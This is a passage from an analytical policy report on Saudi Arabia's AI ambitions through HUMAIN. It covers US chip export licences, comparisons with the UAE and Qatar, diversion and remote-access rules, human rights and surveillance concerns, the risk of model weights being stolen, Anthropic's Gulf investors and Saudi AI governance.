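In September 2026 Soliman told Hancock that Saudi Arabia did not have A:5 status "yet". Nothing public suggests that this had changed by early December. A rule of 19 November formally scrapped most of the AI diffusion rule and restored the earlier licence requirement for countries in Group D:4, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Saudi Arabia is still in that group.

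This affects American companies in the kingdom as well as HUMAIN. Amazon and xAI can send advanced chips to their own data centres in the UAE without a licence, but their projects with HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia still need one. The November rule also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion to China. It exempted American-headquartered companies in those countries if exporters report their shipments. Saudi Arabia seems to have no similar exemption, so an American cloud company may now find it easier to send chips to Malaysia than to Saudi Arabia.

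Qatar has also moved ahead of Saudi Arabia in the number of chips approved. On 23 November the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a deal for "tens of billions of dollars" of chips in *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI.) Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) put the total at 300,000 chips, of which up to 200,000 will go into American-owned data centres. That leaves at least 100,000 for other operators, nearly three times HUMAIN's known allowance.

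Further Saudi approvals may depend on politics in Washington. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had his own ties to Gulf leaders, resigned in November and has since returned. Hancock reported that the upheaval had given American lawmakers new arguments for several chip-control bills. One, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to include a way to verify their location. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace expected Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts but pay more attention to compliance.

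### The two programmes compared

| Measure | Saudi Arabia | UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Main institutions | HUMAIN builds, operates and invests | G42 builds and operates, MGX invests |
| Main American partners | Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Google, xAI | Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle |
| Planned AI capacity | 1.9 or 3 GW by 2030, more than 6 GW by 2034 | 5 GW at the Abu Dhabi campus |
| AI capacity running | At least one AMD system, size not given | No total published |
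| All data-centre capacity per head | 12 watts | About 50 watts |
| Access to advanced chips | By licence | No licence for listed buyers |

The UAE's plan centres on one planned campus, a fifth of which is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is developing with American companies. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* reported that the cluster was due to start in 2026 and that American customers would use and resell its computing power. By July, when Varghese's *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips* explained the new rules, Gulf News had already reported that a first batch of advanced chips had reached the country. It is unclear how many are running.

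The UAE's lead over Saudi Arabia in data-centre capacity is smaller in total than per head. Alvarez & Marsal puts the UAE at 50 watts per person, which for about 11 million people comes to around 550 megawatts, compared with Saudi Arabia's 467. Saudi Arabia has about three times as many people, so it would need about 1,750 megawatts to match the UAE per head. That is close to HUMAIN's lower target for 2030, although these figures cover all data centres, not only those for AI.

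The UAE's clearest advantage is access to chips, and G42 has made large concessions to get it. Fortune (2023) reported that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had promised to phase out equipment from Huawei, the blacklisted Chinese company that supplied some of its servers. The promise helped secure a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024. In February 2026 G42 built monitoring to American specifications into its data centres, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

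G42 may now give up control as well. Bloomberg reported that its executives had held exploratory talks with American companies about selling a majority stake, which could help it keep getting chips after April 2027. If the sale goes ahead, the company that Saudi officials reportedly wanted to match would no longer be a national champion in the usual sense.

Soliman told Hancock that HUMAIN was seeking outside capital for the same reason, to prepare for "a G42-style arrangement with Washington". This is plausible, but HUMAIN's new shareholder is Aramco, so the Saudi state still controls all of it. Neither foreign funding for individual data centres nor a minority listing in New York would make HUMAIN American. If Washington applied the UAE's terms to Saudi Arabia, PIF might have to choose between control of HUMAIN and easy access to chips.

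### Diversion and remote access

The main American objection to Gulf sales is that the chips could end up helping China. Fortune reported that some Pentagon officials doubted in 2025 that G42 would fully cut its Chinese ties. G42 answered that it had "gold-standard" security to prevent chips from being diverted. According to Semafor, Saudi Arabia has kept warmer relations with Chinese technology companies than the UAE has. This may make American officials more cautious about HUMAIN.

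Large AI systems are fairly easy to count. One GB300 rack holds 72 GPUs and weighs more than a tonne, so inspectors can check whether it is still in the building. But licences and the size of the equipment do not always prevent diversion. EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* reported in December 2026 that Chinese financing records list a GB300 rack as security for a $14 million loan in Shanghai. The case shows how a licensed shipment could be diverted, but it involves Malaysia and is not direct evidence about the Gulf.

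Chinese companies do not need to move chips to China if they can rent them abroad. Guidance issued in May 2026 confirmed that companies headquartered in China need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*). It did not settle how the rules apply when such a company rents time in someone else's data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), now requires a licence for data centres that supply "significant" compute to Chinese companies. Operators already supplying it have 90 days to obtain a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

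The threshold for "significant" is low, at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. About 760 H100 chips would reach it, or a few hundred of the newer Blackwell chips, which draw around one megawatt. Linked data centres count together, so HUMAIN could rent only a tiny part of its planned capacity to Chinese customers before it needed American permission. Enforcement depends on operators finding out who ultimately owns each customer, which is harder than checking how much hardware a customer uses.

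### Chinese suppliers and American jurisdiction

Supporters of the sales argue that refusing them would push Gulf buyers towards Chinese technology. Soliman's memo says that clear standards for American exports would encourage emerging markets to choose American chips over Chinese ones. It also argues that, to stay ahead of China, the United States needs more computing capacity than it can build at home. Chinese technology is already available in Saudi Arabia, where Huawei opened a cloud region in 2023.

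Chinese suppliers may not be able to replace Nvidia at the scale HUMAIN wants. From December 2025 to May 2026, the Trump administration approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). If China's largest technology companies still want American chips, Chinese manufacturers probably have few competitive chips of their own to spare for Saudi Arabia.

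Those approvals also weaken the case for withholding chips from the Gulf because of China. Washington approved about 25 times as many chips for Chinese companies in six months as it is known to have approved for HUMAIN. The chips approved for China were probably less powerful, so a diverted GB300 could still give a Chinese developer a chip it cannot buy legally.

A stronger argument for the sales is that American operators must obey American law even in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, and the US government can punish them at home if they break it. The UAE's list of approved buyers and the large American share of the Qatar deal both reflect a preference for American operators. The argument works best for projects like Google's hub near Dammam, where Google would probably keep operational control. It is weaker for HUMAIN's own cloud, where Washington's main leverage is the threat to block future chip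 sales.

American ownership does not remove the host country's influence either. The host government controls the land, power supply and permits, and its leverage grows as American companies move more work there. The UAE's promise to invest equally in data centres in the United States partly addresses this concern, because it adds capacity there as well as in the Gulf.

### The March 2026 drone strikes

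In early March 2026, during the Iran war, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon moved customers' work to other regions and expected a "prolonged" recovery. Hancock called the attacks the first military strikes to directly target and disrupt a major American technology company's data centres.

Ordinary cloud services can survive the loss of a building if the operator has copies of the data and spare servers elsewhere. A large AI cluster is harder to replace because few companies have a gigawatt of idle GPUs, so a successful attack on Stargate UAE could halt a customer's work for months. HUMAIN plans to spread its capacity over several sites, which would limit the damage from any one strike. Riyadh is well inland, but Dammam is on the Gulf coast, facing Iran.

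HUMAIN told Bloomberg in September that the war had not delayed its plans. Customers may be more cautious, which matters financially because HUMAIN borrows against their contracts. The strikes did not deter Washington from giving the UAE its new status four months later.

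## Human rights, AI safety and Saudi AI governance

American officials who oppose chip sales to the Gulf worry mostly about China, while human rights groups and some AI researchers worry more about what the Saudi state would do with the computing power.

### Surveillance and the fund behind HUMAIN

Two weeks after Bloomberg reported on Project Transcendence, the campaign group Human Rights Watch published a 95-page report on PIF. The report's summary, *Saudi Arabia* (2024), concludes that the fund has "facilitated and benefited from" abuses and that the crown prince has unchecked control of it. PIF acquired some of its companies in the 2017 "anti-corruption" crackdown, when the authorities detained members of the Saudi elite and extorted their property. One of them, Sky Prime Aviation, owned the two planes that took Saudi agents to Istanbul in 2018, where they murdered the journalist Jamal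 Khashoggi. The crown prince has denied ordering the killing, but a US intelligence assessment released in 2021 concluded that he had approved an operation to capture or kill Khashoggi. PIF's ownership of the planes does not show that anyone at the fund knew what the flights were for.

The report also covers Neom, where HUMAIN is now building at Oxagon. Saudi authorities forcibly evicted members of the Huwaitat tribe from the planned Neom area and killed one resident who protested. Courts sentenced two others to 50 years in prison and three to death for resisting. The summary does not mention Oxagon, and HUMAIN did not yet exist, so this is evidence about the company's owner and chairman rather than its own conduct. Human Rights Watch advised businesses to investigate human rights risks before working with PIF, and to suspend the relationship if they could not avoid serious harm. The summary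 includes no response from PIF.

Evidence of digital surveillance goes back further. In May 2021, 32 organisations urged Google to halt its plan for a cloud region in the kingdom. Their joint statement, Human Rights Watch's *Saudi Arabia* (2021), describes several cases. Citizen Lab, a Canadian research centre, concluded with "high confidence" that spyware had infected the phone of a Saudi activist in Canada in 2018. Also in 2018, an Amnesty International employee received a link that would have installed Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. In 2019 the US Justice Department charged two Twitter employees with spying on dissidents' accounts for Saudi Arabia, and an American jury convicted one of them in 2022. Saudi authorities unmasked Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, an anonymous critic on Twitter, and a court sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Human Rights Watch's *World Report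 2025* (2025) describes long sentences and the death penalty for peaceful online expression.

None of these operations needed a data centre in Saudi Arabia. A local one would make access easier, because Saudi officials could order its operator to hand over data, arrest its staff or enter the building. Google publishes figures on the government requests it receives through formal channels, but the Twitter employees allegedly bypassed such channels.

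Google told the campaigners that it had commissioned an independent human rights assessment and acted on the findings. The digital rights group Access Now said Google did not specify what it had done or whether anyone had consulted the users who might be affected. The campaigners wanted Google to publish a summary of the findings and say which government requests it would refuse. The campaign group SumOfUs then submitted a shareholder proposal asking the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, to commission an assessment of cloud sites in countries with poor human rights records. Google went ahead with the cloud region and later signed the hub deal with PIF.

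AI makes it much cheaper to read what people write. If each of Saudi Arabia's roughly 35 million residents wrote ten 50-token messages a day (a token is a word or part of one), a small model could sort all 17.5 billion tokens for $1,750 a day, at an illustrative price of ten cents per million. That would take a few servers, which the kingdom already has. Analysing live video would need more computing power, but still far less than the gigawatts HUMAIN is planning. Withholding advanced chips would therefore do little to prevent AI surveillance. The human rights evidence is a stronger argument against going into business with PIF, or storing sensitive data in the kingdom, than against Saudi computing capacity as such.

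### Running the most capable models in an autocracy

A separate objection concerns AI much more powerful than message monitoring requires. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner 2024), published in June 2024, five months before the Bloomberg report. He predicted that AI would soon give whoever led in it a decisive military and economic advantage. The essay's section on data centres argues that the United States should therefore build the largest clusters at home, even if Middle Eastern autocracies offer cheaper power. A host government could steal a model's weights or seize the data centre and run the model itself. The mere ability to do these things could also give it influence over the developer.

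Weights are much easier to smuggle than chips. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors who count racks would not notice the theft. Developers can encrypt a model while it runs, but Aschenbrenner warned against relying on this because attackers often defeat hardware encryption through side channels. These include tiny variations in timing or power use, which someone who controls the building is well placed to measure.

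He was especially worried about inference clusters, which run finished models for users. He expected them to be larger than training clusters and less well protected, even though they hold the same weights. A promise to keep training in America would therefore not remove the risk from a Saudi site.

But Aschenbrenner also thought security at American AI companies was little better than at a "random startup". He wanted data centres cut off from outside networks, with guards and vetted staff as at a military base, so that they could withstand a determined foreign government. Hackers can attack an ordinary commercial data centre in either Texas or Riyadh, but Riyadh is more dangerous because the Saudi government also has physical access and few legal limits on using it.

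Supporters of engagement reply that America cannot build everything at home. *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight*, a working paper by Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda (2025) for the research organisation RAND, cites estimates that the United States had added only about 1 gigawatt of generating capacity a year since 2010, compared with 50 in China. One American power line, TransWest Express, broke ground more than 15 years after it was proposed. Gulf governments can move faster because they can direct money and state companies to a project even when the market would not support it. The paper's Saudi example is Neom, though Neom also shows that fast decisions do not guarantee a finished project.

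The same concentration of power makes contracts less secure, because a ruler who can override the market to build a data centre may also be able to set aside the agreement with the company operating in it.

However, the dependence is mutual. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) models how much a government should open its AI sector to foreign partners. In the model, each further step towards openness brings a smaller benefit but adds the same amount of risk. The paper concludes that partial openness with safeguards is best for Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The model's assumptions make a compromise likely from the start, so the result is weak evidence for any particular deal. Still, the kingdom needs American chips, which Washington could withhold if Riyadh abuses its position.

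Whether that threat would deter a seizure depends on how powerful AI becomes. If Saudi Arabia seized a foreign data centre today, it would lose its chip supply and probably most of its other foreign customers. Aschenbrenner had in mind a future crisis in which a government might accept those losses to get the models.

### Hosting, chips, shares and training

The argument is strongest when a foreign developer runs its best models on servers inside the kingdom. The 500-megawatt data centre planned for xAI would hold about 160,000 GPUs if it had the same ratio of GPUs to power as HUMAIN's latest Nvidia plan. If xAI came to depend on it, the Saudi government could do serious damage just by cutting off the power. A developer could limit the risk by keeping its newest weights elsewhere and using the Saudi site for older models.

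The Saudi state does not need to seize the chips that HUMAIN owns, and it can use them for anything that Saudi law and the American licence allow. It could run open models, whose weights anyone can download, so stopping theft from American companies would not be enough. Washington has leverage here too, because chips age quickly and need replacing.

Shares in an AI company do not normally give their owner access to its weights or the power to switch anything off. HUMAIN's $3 billion investment in xAI is therefore much less dangerous than hosting xAI's models would be. An investor's influence comes mainly from the developer's need for more money, and grows if the investor also provides computing power.

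Training its own frontier models would give Saudi Arabia the most independence. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could keep authoritarian governments in power for an extremely long time. To use it this way, an autocracy would need reliable control of the system, not just a stake in the company that made it. HUMAIN has not yet built a frontier model and is a long way from controlling a superintelligent system.

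### Anthropic and Gulf money

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has changed its position on Gulf investment more publicly than its rivals. In March 2024, CNBC reported that the company had ruled out Saudi buyers for the 8% stake held by the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. A source said Anthropic's executives had cited national security, according to The Block, a cryptocurrency news site.

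In July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek money from the UAE and Qatar. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes his internal message, which WIRED had obtained. Amodei acknowledged that the investment would "enrich dictators" but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle for running a business. The American Bazaar reported that he thought Anthropic needed the capital to stay competitive. He wanted the investment to be purely financial and still opposed large training clusters in the Middle East.

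In September 2025, Anthropic named Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, as a "significant" investor in a $13 billion funding round, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). The fund also joined Anthropic's $65 billion round in 2026, as did Abu Dhabi's MGX. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reported that MGX, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, also owned stakes in OpenAI and xAI.

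Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, accused Anthropic of a double standard. In May 2026 the company had published a policy paper warning that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments, especially China's, without mentioning that Abu Dhabi owned part of Anthropic. Amodei's distinction between money and computing power answers some of this criticism, because a minority shareholder gets much less than a government that controls the data centre, but it does not explain why the paper left out the stake.

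Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 makes it much harder for the company to exclude any country's money. Al-Monitor's *What Anthropic’s record $81 billion IPO means for Gulf investors* (2026) put the company's value at about $1.5 trillion and named Qatari and Emirati backers, but no Saudi ones. PIF could now buy shares on the open market, though its 2025 profit of $17 billion would pay for only about 1% of the company. Anthropic could still turn down a private Saudi investment or refuse to put its models in Saudi data centres.

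### HUMAIN's safety practice

In a frontier safety framework, an AI developer identifies dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describes how it will test for them and what it will do if a model has them. In December 2025 the evaluation group METR counted twelve companies with such frameworks, including G42 but not HUMAIN. HUMAIN may have published one since then, though it arguably had less need to because it was not training frontier models.

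HUMAIN faces more immediate risks as a host. Customers need to know who has physical access to their servers, how the company protects model weights and how soon it would report a break-in. A framework written for model developers might cover little of this. Public incident reports would be especially useful because a customer may not be able to detect theft by the data center's operators.

SDAIA, the government's AI agency, developed the Arabic model Allam before HUMAIN took it over. The model's 2024 technical paper reported results on Arabic and English tests of knowledge and reasoning. Those scores measure ability, so they are weak evidence of whether the model would help with a crime or how it handles political questions.

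HUMAIN promotes Allam as a model that understands Arabic and Islamic culture. Singh and Sengupta count embedding local values as one of four parts of national control over AI, along with data, computing power and models. They also ask whose values these are and whether they have democratic legitimacy. Saudi courts imprison people for criticising the government, so the company has an obvious reason to make Allam avoid such criticism. Outside testers could check for this by asking Allam, in Arabic and English, about Khashoggi's murder and about similar killings by other governments. If Allam answered only the questions about other governments, religious or general safety rules would be unlikely to explain the difference.

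### Saudi rules and international commitments

Saudi Arabia has a binding data protection law, but its main AI policies and international statements are voluntary or set goals for the government.

| Document | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| National Strategy for Data and AI | 2020 | Sets government targets |
| Personal Data Protection Law | In force 2023, fully enforceable 2024 | Binding, with exceptions for the state |
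| AI Ethics Principles | 2023 | Voluntary |
| Global AI Hub Law | Draft published in 2025 | None while it remains a draft |
| Bletchley Declaration | 2023 | Political commitment |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 2024 | Political commitment |

SDAIA, which King Salman created in 2019, is responsible for both promoting AI and supervising data protection. Its national strategy set targets for a top-15 ranking, investment and training. The agency also works with the interior ministry on camera systems that monitor crowds during the hajj. It is therefore poorly placed to act as an independent check on state surveillance, particularly since it answers to the prime minister, who is also the crown prince.

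The data protection law gives people rights over their personal information and allows fines of up to 5 million riyals ($1.3 million), which courts can double for repeat offences. Disclosing sensitive data to harm someone is punishable by up to two years in prison. But public bodies can process data without consent for security or judicial purposes. This exemption covers much of what human rights groups fear most, and it leaves dissidents under investigation by the security services with little protection.

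SDAIA's ethics principles include fairness, privacy, safety and accountability, and they sort AI systems by risk. Companies can use them as a guide but face no penalty for ignoring them.

The draft Global AI Hub Law is aimed at foreign customers. The Saudi communications regulator published it in April 2025 and took comments until mid-May. It would allow "data embassies", data centres in the kingdom where information remains under another country's law. A foreign government could have a site for its own use or agree terms for a private operator to run one. A third type would let a Saudi provider store customers' data under the law of a chosen foreign state. Estonia keeps copies of important government data in Luxembourg under a similar arrangement.

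The law was still a draft at the end of 2025. If it passes, it could give foreign customers a clear legal claim against Saudi officials who demand their data. It would also make openly seizing a data centre a breach of an international agreement, at least where a foreign government had signed one. It would not stop secret theft, and ordinary Saudi users would remain under Saudi law.

Saudi Arabia has taken part in the main international AI safety talks. It joined 27 other countries and the European Union in backing the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. It also supported the ministerial statement at the Seoul summit in May 2024. It nominated an SDAIA official to the advisory panel for the first International AI Safety Report, a January 2025 review of the evidence on AI risks. Panel members commented on drafts, while independent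 experts decided what to write.

SDAIA organises Riyadh's own forum, the Global AI Summit. At the 2024 summit, ICESCO, the Islamic world's educational and cultural organisation, launched a voluntary charter on AI ethics for Muslim countries.

Sixteen AI developers, including Amazon, Google, xAI and G42, made their own commitments in Seoul to publish safety frameworks and set limits beyond which they would not develop or deploy a model. HUMAIN did not exist yet, and the Saudi government's signature on the ministerial statement does not bind the company to these commitments. The strictest rules on HUMAIN's computing power probably come from its American chip licences, which the US government wrote to protect the technology rather than Saudi citizens.
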